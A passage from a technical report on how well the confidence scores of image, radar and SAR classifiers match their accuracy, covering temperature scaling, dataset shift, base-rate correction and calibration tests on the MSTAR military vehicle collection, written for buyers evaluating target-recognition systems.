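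Larger models still had higher calibration error than smaller ones in most families, but the difference was small. From a smaller vision transformer to a larger one, the share of mistakes fell from 19.4 to 11.8 percent, while ECE rose only from 0.010 to 0.017. The amount of earlier training data also made little difference. One BiT model had an ECE of 0.018 or 0.019 after temperature scaling, whether it first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Because neither size nor earlier training fully explained the differences, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major factor.

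Most of the models that Minderer and colleagues tested were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family whose developers had used label smoothing. This technique changes the training target from "truck, 100 percent" to, say, "truck, 90 percent" and spreads the rest over all the labels. Pushing the probability of "truck" above the target then raises the loss, which stops the growth in scores described above. When the researchers trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of label smoothing, the smoothing lowered the network's confidence. They advise developers to train without label smoothing and use temperature scaling afterwards.

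More recent models can be substantially underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were less confident on ImageNet than their accuracy justified. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Label smoothing and similar techniques may explain the underconfidence, since recent models make heavy use of them.

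ConvNeXt's ECE is close to the 9.19 percent that Guo and colleagues measured on birds, but one model was probably overconfident and the other underconfident. Vendors should therefore report both the ECE and whether confidence was too high or too low.

Hekler and colleagues then trained the models further on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, which ranged in size from about 800 images to more than 110,000. On all four, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Military collections are probably more like these datasets than like ImageNet, because they also tend to have few classes, uneven numbers of examples per class and limited data. A vendor's ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence of how well a vehicle recogniser is calibrated.

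### Where overconfidence persists

A recent example comes from radio sensing, which is closer to radar than photography is. In *MUSE*, Bhat, Nehvi and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to recognise gestures, people and positions from millimetre-wave signals reflected off people. The model was overconfident on all four classification datasets, and temperature scaling cut its ECE by 45 to 70 percent.

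| Task | Samples | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gestures | 36,344 | 97.6% | 0.023 | 0.007 | 1.90 |
| Identifying people by gait | 1,318 | 87.0% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 1.54 |
| Locating a person indoors | 2,177 | 81.1% | 0.160 | 0.078 | 1.57 |
| Ten gestures | 865 | 79.7% | 0.180 | 0.100 | 1.84 |

Bhat and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, or about 87 samples for the ten-gesture task. Some of the remaining error of 0.100 may therefore be noise, even though they averaged the results over three training runs. Their network used an output layer that adds up evidence for each class instead of a softmax layer. They chose it because it can express uncertainty, but the network was still overconfident. Lee and Kim likewise found temperature scaling the most effective of the standard corrections they compared on radar images of military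 vehicles.

*Calibration in One Go* (2026) offers weaker evidence about vision transformers. Temperature scaling lowered one model's log loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.81 to 0.76. The improvement suggests some miscalibration, but log loss doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

Models that combine images and language can become less well calibrated when they reason step by step before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that such reasoning made softmax confidence less accurate in the large majority of tests, and in one case expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Confidence measured by how often repeated answers agreed was better calibrated with reasoning than without it. Buyers therefore need to test such a system in the reasoning mode that operators will use.

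A model that runs on a drone may have to be compressed to fit on a small processor, and compression is another possible source of error. Quantisation compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes quantisation's effect on calibration as largely unexplored and compares a large model stored in 4 bits with a much smaller one stored in 16. The two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression. A buyer should test the compressed version the vendor will deliver, because results for the original may not apply to it.

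### What a buyer can infer without seeing the training

Some writers treat overconfidence as a property of deep networks in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites the 2017 experiment as showing that transformers are overconfident, although Guo and colleagues didn't test any. A better argument for the general view is that log loss rewards larger scores in any network that can fit its training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead concludes that calibration depends heavily on the architecture family and that studies of modern networks have reached conflicting conclusions.

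The two positions are partly compatible. Training with log loss tends to make networks overconfident, but weight decay, label smoothing and the choice of when to stop training can weaken or reverse this tendency. BiT's uncorrected calibration was much better than that of the 2017 ResNets, but the two sets of results agreed after temperature scaling. This suggests that training set the overall level of confidence, which a single temperature can correct, while the remaining error was typical of the ResNet design. But the medical results show that a ranking of architectures on one kind of data may not hold on another.

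A buyer who believes that all deep networks are overconfident would discount every confidence a vendor's system reports. That is a reasonable precaution for an untested system, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model like ConvNeXt. If the buyer instead believes that overconfidence depends on architecture and training, they would ask the vendor about both. The vendor may refuse to answer, and the buyer can infer little from the architecture's name alone. Transformers were well calibrated on ImageNet, worse calibrated than convolutional networks on medical images, and overconfident on radio signals.

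The buyer can instead fit a temperature to the delivered system's probabilities, using labelled images that resemble the training data. A temperature clearly above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one clearly below 1 indicates underconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, but this would hide underconfidence, so the buyer should also record the unrestricted value. If the vendor has already applied a correction, the result applies to the corrected system, which operators will use.

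When two systems differ in both accuracy and calibration, accuracy may matter more. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of models in a setting where users could reject low-confidence labels for a fixed penalty. In one pair, the first model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the second model's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless users rejected more than about 70 percent of the labels. But the calculation penalized every mistake equally, whereas for a military user, labelling a bus "launcher" can be far worse than labelling a launcher "truck".

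## What happens to calibration when the data change

The experiments in the previous section mostly tested networks on new images from the same source as their training images. A military system will also meet conditions its developers never sampled, as the Air Force program did when it received data from a second sensor. Researchers call any such difference dataset shift. Three kinds matter most here:

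- **Changed appearance.** The objects belong to known classes but look different, for example because of fog, a new viewing angle or a noisier sensor.
- **Changed base rates.** Each class looks the same as before, but launchers are rarer or more common than they were in the test.
- **Unknown classes.** The system meets objects that are not on its list of labels.

*ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of farmland images, calls changed appearance "covariate shift" and changed base rates "prior probability shift". It also lists concept shift, in which the correct label for the same image changes. This would happen if an army began hiding launchers under the canvas of ordinary cargo trucks.

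### The 2019 experiment with distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changed as images became more distorted. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The distortions did not change the correct labels.

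The researchers compared the uncorrected softmax confidence with several alternatives. Temperature scaling used a temperature fitted to undistorted images. Dropout ran the network many times, with random parts switched off each time, and averaged the outputs. An ensemble averaged the outputs of ten networks, each trained separately from a different random start. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of its input categories.

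The table shows the median ECE over the distorted versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Data | ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
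| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Accuracy fell and ECE rose with every method tested as the photographs became more distorted. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. It was still better than no correction on the photographs, but it made calibration worse on the advertising data. Ensembles had the lowest ECE on heavily distorted photographs, but their ECE on the advertising data was no better than the uncorrected model's.

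An invented example shows how a temperature fitted to clear images can leave a classifier overconfident in fog. A classifier with two labels, truck and launcher, gives its chosen label a raw score 3 higher than the other, so its confidence is 0.95. On clear images it is right 85 percent of the time, and a temperature of 1.73 lowers its confidence to 0.85. In fog the difference in scores shrinks to 2.4 and the accuracy falls to 60 percent, but the old temperature only lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.80. Matching the accuracy would take a temperature of 5.9, which nobody can calculate without labelled images taken in fog.

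An ensemble can lower its confidence without such images, because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. If three of five networks label an image "truck" at 0.95 and the other two label it "launcher" at 0.95, the average for "truck" is 0.59. But if all five make the same mistake at 0.95, the average stays at 0.95. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one, which may be too much for a small drone.

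### Newer tests on satellite, infrared and medical images

The recent test closest to military surveillance is *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which uses satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained a small output layer on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity to four collections of scenes.

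| Condition | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite or aerial training | ECE, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Cloud at level 5 covers the whole image, so no classifier could be accurate. A calibrated classifier would have reported low confidence, but almost all the classifiers tested were overconfident. The encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had higher average ECE than those trained on photographs in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. The two groups also differ in design and size, so the type of training images may not be the cause. Still, a vendor can't assume that training on overhead imagery protects calibration.

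A low ECE on clear images also didn't predict a low ECE under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE in both conditions. At cloud level 3, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 16 encoders, but agreement declined as each of the three distortions became more severe. A buyer who chooses the best-calibrated system on clear images may therefore not get the best-calibrated one in bad weather.

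Temperature scaling didn't help on average. At cloud level 3 it raised the mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite and aerial group, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph group. Ensembles helped some encoders and made others slightly worse. This seems to contradict the 2019 result. The difference may arise because Lehmann and colleagues trained five output layers on the same encoder, so all five shared its mistakes, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks. Ovadia and colleagues also found that methods applied only to the last layer did poorly on distorted images.

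*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks with real rather than artificial shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides from a different staining process. On the shifted data, ensembles of three separately trained models were better calibrated than single models. The best results came from correcting each model by temperature scaling before averaging. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

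The advantage may not extend to systems that locate objects as well as label them. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that ensembles and dropout calibrated poorly in three-dimensional object detection, even on familiar data, and also reduced accuracy. A system's calibration therefore still needs to be tested even if the vendor states that it uses an ensemble.

New training methods can help too. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method with lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But those distortions are artificial, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simpler ones on real shifts.

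A second sensor can keep a system calibrated under cloud. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested models that combine optical images with radar, which passes through cloud. The confidence of the paper's own model stayed close to its accuracy in cloudy areas. This test was less severe than the one by Lehmann and colleagues, because the radar still supplied information where the optical image had none.

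For infrared images from drones, measured calibration also depends on what the tester counts as a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studies the detection of people who may appear only 4 pixels wide and 12 tall. If the detector draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far to one side, its overlap with the true box is only a third of the area the two boxes cover together. A common rule requires at least half, so this detection would count as a mistake. Training a detector to lower its confidence on such near misses made it underconfident about people it had found. A tester who compares infrared systems at different distances should therefore check that the scoring rule suits small targets.

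### A car radar in a new environment

*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2021) measured how a real change of scene affects a radar classifier. A car with a radar on its front bumper drove past seven kinds of object, including cars, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. The researchers trained ten networks on data from one scene, then tested them on later drives through that scene and in a second scene with a different layout, different driving patterns and different models of some objects.

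They fitted three corrections to 2,446 samples from the first scene. Besides temperature scaling, they used a Gaussian process, which fits a flexible curve to the outputs, and I-Max, which sorts the outputs into bins and assigns each bin a new confidence.

| Correction | Accuracy, familiar scene | ECE, familiar scene | Accuracy, new scene | ECE, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 0.117 | 59.40% | 0.307 |
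| Temperature scaling | 81.67% | 0.064 | 59.40% | 0.224 |
| I-Max | 81.60% | 0.011 | 59.15% | 0.155 |
| Gaussian process | 81.67% | 0.019 | 59.41% | 0.134 |

If the uncorrected networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points, from about 0.93 in the familiar scene to 0.90 in the new one, while their accuracy fell by 22 points. All three corrections helped in both scenes, but even the best left a higher ECE in the new scene than the uncorrected networks had in the familiar one. A buyer who tested the system only in the familiar scene would have recorded an ECE of 0.011, when its ECE in the new scene was 14 times as large.

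The change was also fairly mild, since both scenes were stationary arrangements of the same seven kinds of object, recorded with the same radar. When Patel and colleagues artificially corrupted the signals at three levels of severity, accuracy fell to 76, 51 and 37 percent, and the networks' confidence again did not fall to match. Lee and Kim expect shift to be a significant problem for radar images of military vehicles too, especially when training data are limited.

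Temperature scaling reduced ECE in the new radar scene but did not change it on average for the cloudy satellite images. This is probably because the radar networks were already badly overconfident in the familiar scene, so the fitted temperature lowered their confidence in the new scene too. The satellite classifiers were nearly calibrated on clear images, so there was little to correct.

Results for two of the encoders in the satellite study support this explanation. Their ECEs on clear images were almost equal, at 0.062 for Prithvi and 0.064 for Swin-Tiny. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clear images and Swin-Tiny underconfident, so temperature scaling would have raised Swin-Tiny's confidence, and cloud then made its labels less accurate. A temperature below 1 is therefore risky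 for a system that will be used in unfamiliar conditions, even if it improves calibration on the original data.

### Objects that are not on the list

When an object belongs to an unknown class, every label the classifier can output is wrong. Suppose a classifier is correct 90 percent of the time when it labels vehicles from known classes with 0.90 confidence. If one in five objects labeled with that confidence belongs to an unknown class, the classifier's accuracy at that confidence level falls to 72 percent.

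*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) uses two sets of photographs to separate unknown classes from changed appearance. ImageNet-A contains difficult pictures of known classes, which a better classifier could label correctly. ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside those classes, such as verdigris, the green coating on weathered copper. None of the classifier's labels is right for these pictures, so it should report low confidence.

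Classifiers often report high confidence on inputs from classes that were not in their training data. Patel and colleagues tested their radar networks on five such classes of object, including sandbags and concrete blocks, and the networks labelled them with very high confidence. Ovadia and colleagues obtained a similar result with DNA sequences. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

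Temperature scaling can't correct a classifier's confidence on an object that fits none of its labels, because softmax always divides the full probability among those labels. The system needs a way to reject such objects, such as an extra "none of these" label or a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A classifier can also become badly calibrated when no individual object looks any different. Suppose that it separates targets from all other objects, and that a share π of the objects in its test set were targets. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image x shows a target:

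P(target | x) / P(other | x) = [p(x | target) / p(x | other)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is how much more often targets produce such an image than other objects do. It doesn't depend on how common targets are. If the base rate changes to π′ and each class looks the same as before, only the second factor changes. The old odds can therefore be updated with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

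The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old prior odds. In an invented example, half the objects in the test set are targets, and 90 percent of the images to which the classifier gives a target probability of 0.90 show targets. The odds that such an image shows a target are 9 to 1. In the field, only 1 object in 100 is a target, so the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is 1/12, or about 0.083.

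Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.90 probability of being a target to 9 percent of targets and 1 percent of other objects. If 100 of 10,000 objects in the field are targets, the classifier gives 0.90 to 9 targets and 99 other objects. Only 9 of these 108 objects, or about 8 percent, are targets.

The next table applies the correction to other confidences and base rates.

| Share of targets in the field | Reported 0.90 | Reported 0.99 | Reported 0.999 |
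|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.991 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Where 1 object in 100 is a target, the classifier would have to report almost 0.999 on the balanced scale for its target label to be right 90 percent of the time. The tester therefore needs good evidence that the classifier is calibrated near 1, where a small error makes a large difference to the odds. If the classifier reports 0.999 when the correct balanced figure is 0.99, the corrected probability is 0.50 instead of 0.91.

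With more than two classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The old base rate is the one in the data used to calibrate the probabilities, so the vendor has to disclose it. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the label. The object with a corrected target probability of 0.083 is now much more likely to be something else.

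The correction assumes that each class produces the same range of images as before. This can fail even if no single type of vehicle has changed. "Other" may have consisted mostly of cars in the test but include many fuel tankers in the field, which look more like launchers. If the share of other objects that receive 0.90 rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, there are 297 false alarms for every 9 targets, and the probability that an object with that score is a target falls from 0.083 to 0.03. Camouflaged targets would also break the assumption.

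### Local labels, unlabelled data and withheld confidence

The most direct response to dataset shift is to recalibrate on labelled data from the place where the system will operate. This can correct for changes in appearance and base rates, but it requires someone to establish what each object really was. Random local samples may also contain very few targets. If 1 in 100 objects is a target, a random sample of 200 contains two targets on average and none 13 percent of the time.

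The tester can instead collect, say, 50 local targets and 50 other local objects, recalibrate on that balanced set, and then apply the base-rate correction. The other objects should be a random sample of the non-targets in the area. The result holds only for similar conditions, so a correction fitted in summer may fail in snow.

Some methods try to improve calibration without local labels. Roschewitz and colleagues added texture photographs unrelated to the task to the calibration set, numbering about a tenth of its size. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted data, but it often worsened their calibration on familiar data and tended to harm ensembles. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes filtering fine detail out of training images, on the theory that shift mainly alters such detail. This may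 work better for sensor noise than for a new viewing angle, which changes a vehicle's whole outline.

If only the base rate has changed, the user can estimate it from unlabelled images. Let s be the share of targets that the classifier labels "target", f the share of other objects that it labels "target", and q the share of all field images with that label. Then q = π′s + (1 − π′)f, which gives

π′ = (q − f) / (s − f)

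The tester uses the original labelled test set to measure s, the share of targets the classifier flags, and f, the share of non-targets it flags. The tester then measures q, the share of field images it flags. For example, if s is 0.90, f is 0.05 and q is 0.0585, the estimated base rate of targets in the field is (q − f)/(s − f) = 0.01. With 1,000 field images, the standard error is about 0.009, nearly as large as the estimate. With 10,000 it is about 0.003.

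More images won't correct the estimate if the false alarm rate, f, has changed. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01 but f has risen from 0.05 to 0.06 in the field. The formula then gives 0.022, more than twice the true value. If f has fallen to 0.04, the estimate is slightly negative. The method requires no field labels, but it depends on the same assumption as the correction. A small labelled sample of local objects that are not targets would help test that assumption.

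The third response is to detect unfamiliar data and withhold the confidence score. The simplest version withholds low-confidence labels, but it fails when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong label. In the satellite study, removing the least confident 10 percent of labels improved accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to zero as the distortions became severe.

Basart found that the largest raw score, before softmax, identified unknown classes better than softmax confidence did. This is partly because softmax splits probability between similar classes, so a known object that resembles another known class can look unfamiliar. Lists of military vehicles are likely to contain many similar classes.

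Lehmann and colleagues suggest detecting changes in the data by comparing the encoder's internal values with those for familiar images. But in their tests, distortion changed these values less in the satellite and aerial encoders than in the others, although the classifiers lost just as much accuracy. A detector that relies on these values might therefore miss some harmful changes.

A detector needs no labels in the field, but its developer must set the alarm level using familiar data and assume that harmful shifts will exceed it. Testers can check that assumption only for shifts they can reproduce. They also need to report how often the system outputs no confidence value, since a system that outputs none for most objects could be well calibrated on the rest and still be of little use.

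A detector that examines one image at a time can't detect a change in the base rate of targets, because each image still resembles the training images. The system would have to track the share of images the classifier labels "target" over time. A fall in that share could mean either that targets have become rarer or that the classifier has become worse at recognising them, and distinguishing the two requires examples whose true labels are known.

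## Radar target recognition on MSTAR and synthetic images

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, forms an image by combining the echoes that a moving antenna collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles reflect its signal strongly, so it suits military surveillance. But a vehicle appears in the image as a cluster of bright points, and the pattern changes markedly with the direction and steepness of the radar's view. A classifier therefore needs training images of each vehicle from every side.

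Two angles describe the view. The azimuth is the direction around the vehicle, from 0 to 360 degrees. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks, so 90 degrees is straight down.

### Ten classes, fourteen vehicles

Most research on recognising ground vehicles in SAR images uses one public collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force distributes it, and a standard test plan for it dates from 1998. An airborne radar imaged each vehicle about every degree of azimuth, at one-foot resolution. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the number of images of each vehicle.

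| Class | Type | Vehicles | Images at 17° | Images at 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | Self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | Infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 698 | 587 |
| BRDM2 | Scout car | 1 | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | Armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | Armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | Bulldozer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | Tank | 1 | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | Tank | 3 | 691 | 582 |
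| ZIL131 | Truck | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23-4 | Anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| All | | 14 | 3,671 | 3,203 |

Under standard operating conditions, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Tests under extended operating conditions are harder. Some use images taken at 30 or 45 degrees. The usual test at those angles includes only the 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU23-4, with 863 images at 30 degrees and 878 at 45. Other extended tests use versions of the BMP2 and T72 that were not in the training set, add artificial noise, hide up to half of the vehicle or reduce the resolution.

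Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 variants of the standard MSTAR test and more than 33 of the extended one. Two vendors who both report an accuracy on MSTAR may therefore have run different tests.

### Why high accuracy on MSTAR is weak evidence

The standard test images closely resemble the training images. They show the same vehicles from a depression angle only two degrees lower, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that almost all the azimuths are the same too. The background is also the same, and a classifier can use it to identify the vehicle. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, classifiers can achieve high recognition rates on MSTAR even when the vehicle is missing from the image.

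A classifier that relies on the background could be accurate and well calibrated on the MSTAR test images. If the same vehicles moved to another field, it could mislabel them with the same high confidence. A tester can check for this problem by erasing the vehicle from each test image. A classifier that gets no help from the background can then do no better than answer "BMP2" every time, which is right for 18 percent of the images at 15 degrees. A classifier that is much more accurate than that is using the background. One that reports 0.95 confidence on the erased images is doing so without any evidence from the vehicle.

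Many researchers crop the images to reduce the effect of the background. But they crop to different sizes, and the cropped images may still contain some background, so their results are hard to compare.

Eight of the ten MSTAR classes contain only one vehicle. A classifier that labels the BTR70 test images correctly has recognised the same BTR70 it was trained on, and the test gives no evidence about another one with open hatches or different equipment on its hull. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, mention that gun turrets, doors and removable fuel tanks change a vehicle's radar image. They also believe that all the vehicles stood on the same field, so the ground hardly varies.

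The test images are also public, so a developer can try many networks and publish the one that does best on them, which makes its accuracy and ECE look better than they would on new images. In the standard test, every vehicle belongs to a class the classifier was trained to recognize. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) studies how to reject vehicles outside the list of targets.

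### Lee and Kim's calibration tests

Lee and Kim measured both accuracy and calibration on MSTAR. They first compared three standard corrections after training on 100, 50, 25 and 10 percent of the training images. Temperature scaling worked best. Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ) and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve that converts each confidence into a new one, helped little or made calibration worse.

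BBQ sorts outputs into bins and estimates the accuracy in each bin. To avoid extreme estimates from very few images, it in effect adds α imaginary correct labels and β imaginary wrong ones to each bin:

estimated accuracy = (correct labels + α) / (all labels + α + β)

Changing this α cut ECE from 0.300 to 0.062 in the earlier example. Lee and Kim lowered it from 1 to 0.1 in a test with 10 percent of the training data, or about 367 images. If β stayed at 1, the estimate for an empty bin fell from 0.50 to 0.09. The estimate for a bin with 95 correct labels out of 100 would have stayed at 0.94, so α matters mainly in bins with very little data. A vendor who tried several values of α and reported the best result would be fitting the correction to the test set.

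The remaining log loss of 2.79 was worse than the 2.30 that a program would get by ignoring the image and giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1.

Lee and Kim then trained three networks on the full training set: one with four convolutional layers, one called AConvNet that consists entirely of convolutional layers, and an 18-layer ResNet. They compared temperature scaling with a correction of their own, which predicts the following quantity for each image:

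residual = correctness − confidence

The residual is correctness (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one) minus confidence, so a wrong label at 0.97 has a residual of −0.97 and a right one at 0.80 has a residual of +0.20. A Gaussian process, the flexible curve described earlier, learns to predict the residual from the values inside the network's layers, and the correction adds this prediction to the network's confidence. The last two columns of the table show ECE when the method summarised each layer by its average values and by its maximum values.

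| Network | Test accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | New method, averages | New method, maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | 97.92% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| AConvNet | 76.44% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 92.83% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling doubled the four-layer network's ECE to 0.0209. The network made no mistakes on the validation set, the labelled images Lee and Kim used to fit the temperature, so log loss kept falling as the temperature approached zero. The search stopped at 0.0308, which multiplied every raw score by about 32 and pushed almost every confidence to 1. The ECE therefore nearly equals the network's error rate of 2.08 percent.

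Log loss rose from 0.08 to 0.51. If correct classifications contributed almost nothing to it, the average loss per mistake was about 25, which corresponds to giving the true vehicle a probability of about one in 50 billion. But maximum calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.14, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have approved the correction. Forbidding temperatures below 1 would have prevented the rise in log loss.

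AConvNet's accuracy was 98.64 percent on the validation images but 76.44 percent on the test images, so a developer relying on the validation result would have been badly misled. One training epoch earlier, its test accuracy had been 93.29 percent. Lee and Kim kept the final version because a developer in the field would not have the test labels needed to detect the drop. The temperature they fitted, 1.23, was far too low for the test images.

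The network's confidence also gave little warning. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.95 for AConvNet, at most 0.96 for the ResNet, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for the four-layer network. If the two less accurate networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their averages were at those upper limits, and the three networks differed by no more than 4 percentage points in average confidence but by 21 points in accuracy.

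Lee and Kim's method roughly halved AConvNet's ECE, but it raised the log loss from 1.25 to 1.40, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.04. On the ResNet, their method tripled the maximum calibration error to more than 0.9 because it assigned low confidence to some correct labels. Simpler versions that used only one layer reached an ECE of 0.020 on the ResNet, lower than the full method's. But Lee and Kim acknowledge that a developer can't tell which layer will work best without the test labels. The full method has a similar problem, since averages gave the lower ECE on two networks and maxima on the third.

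They also tested the method on simulated observations of stars and other changing objects in the sky, where the test data included classes missing from training. Accuracy was only 30 percent. The method reduced ECE from 0.268 to 0.165, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.225. This suggests that the method may help most when the data differ strongly from the training data, but the result comes from a different kind of network and signal.

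### Which angles the results cover

Lee and Kim say they trained on 3,671 images at 15 degrees and tested on 3,502 images at 17 and 30 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's table lists 3,671 images at 17 degrees, and Camus and colleagues give the same number. Lee and Kim therefore probably trained at 17 degrees and swapped 15 and 17 in their description. The test set is still unclear, because the standard images at 15 and 30 degrees total 4,066, not 3,502.

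The reversal matters little for the smaller change of angle, which is two degrees either way. The larger change is more interesting for calibration, but Lee and Kim pooled the images at 30 degrees with the others and gave no separate result. AConvNet made about 825 mistakes, and the standard set has 863 images at 30 degrees, so these could account for all the mistakes or very few. The pooled ECE of 0.183 is consistent with a network that is reliable near its training angle but useless further away, and also with one that is equally unreliable at every angle.

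All three networks had validation accuracies close to their training accuracies, which suggests that the validation and training images were taken from the same angle. If so, the temperature fitting did not account for the change of angle.

### How many confident labels remain in each class

The reliability diagrams in Lee and Kim's paper show the share of test images in each confidence bin, but they combine the ten classes. The published figures still allow a rough calculation for the four-layer network, whose average confidence was at least 0.969. If a share s of the images had a confidence above 0.95, the average could not exceed s + 0.95 × (1 − s), so s was at least 0.37. That is about 1,300 of the 3,502 images, or 130 per class if they were spread evenly. The true number is probably much higher, since networks this accurate tend to give most images a confidence close to 1.

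The same kind of calculation shows that the network's maximum calibration error of 0.662 means little, because it comes from a bin with few images. Each bin adds its gap times its share of the images to the ECE, which was 0.0105. The worst bin therefore held at most 1.6 percent of the images, or 55, and may have held only one or two.

The number of test images in each class also limits how well calibration can be checked. MSTAR has 196 test images of the BTR70 at 15 degrees. Suppose a classifier labels 196 images "BTR70" and gives 186 of those labels a confidence above 0.95, with an average of 0.98. If the classifier is calibrated, about four of the 186 labels should be wrong. Twelve mistakes would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but six could easily be chance. The other ten labels would be spread across all the lower confidence bins, with perhaps one or two in each, which is too few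 to estimate accuracy in any of them.

Even a good result on the 186 confident labels would apply only to this BTR70 on this field. Images one degree apart also look alike, so they contain less information than 186 separate encounters would.

### Paired synthetic and measured images

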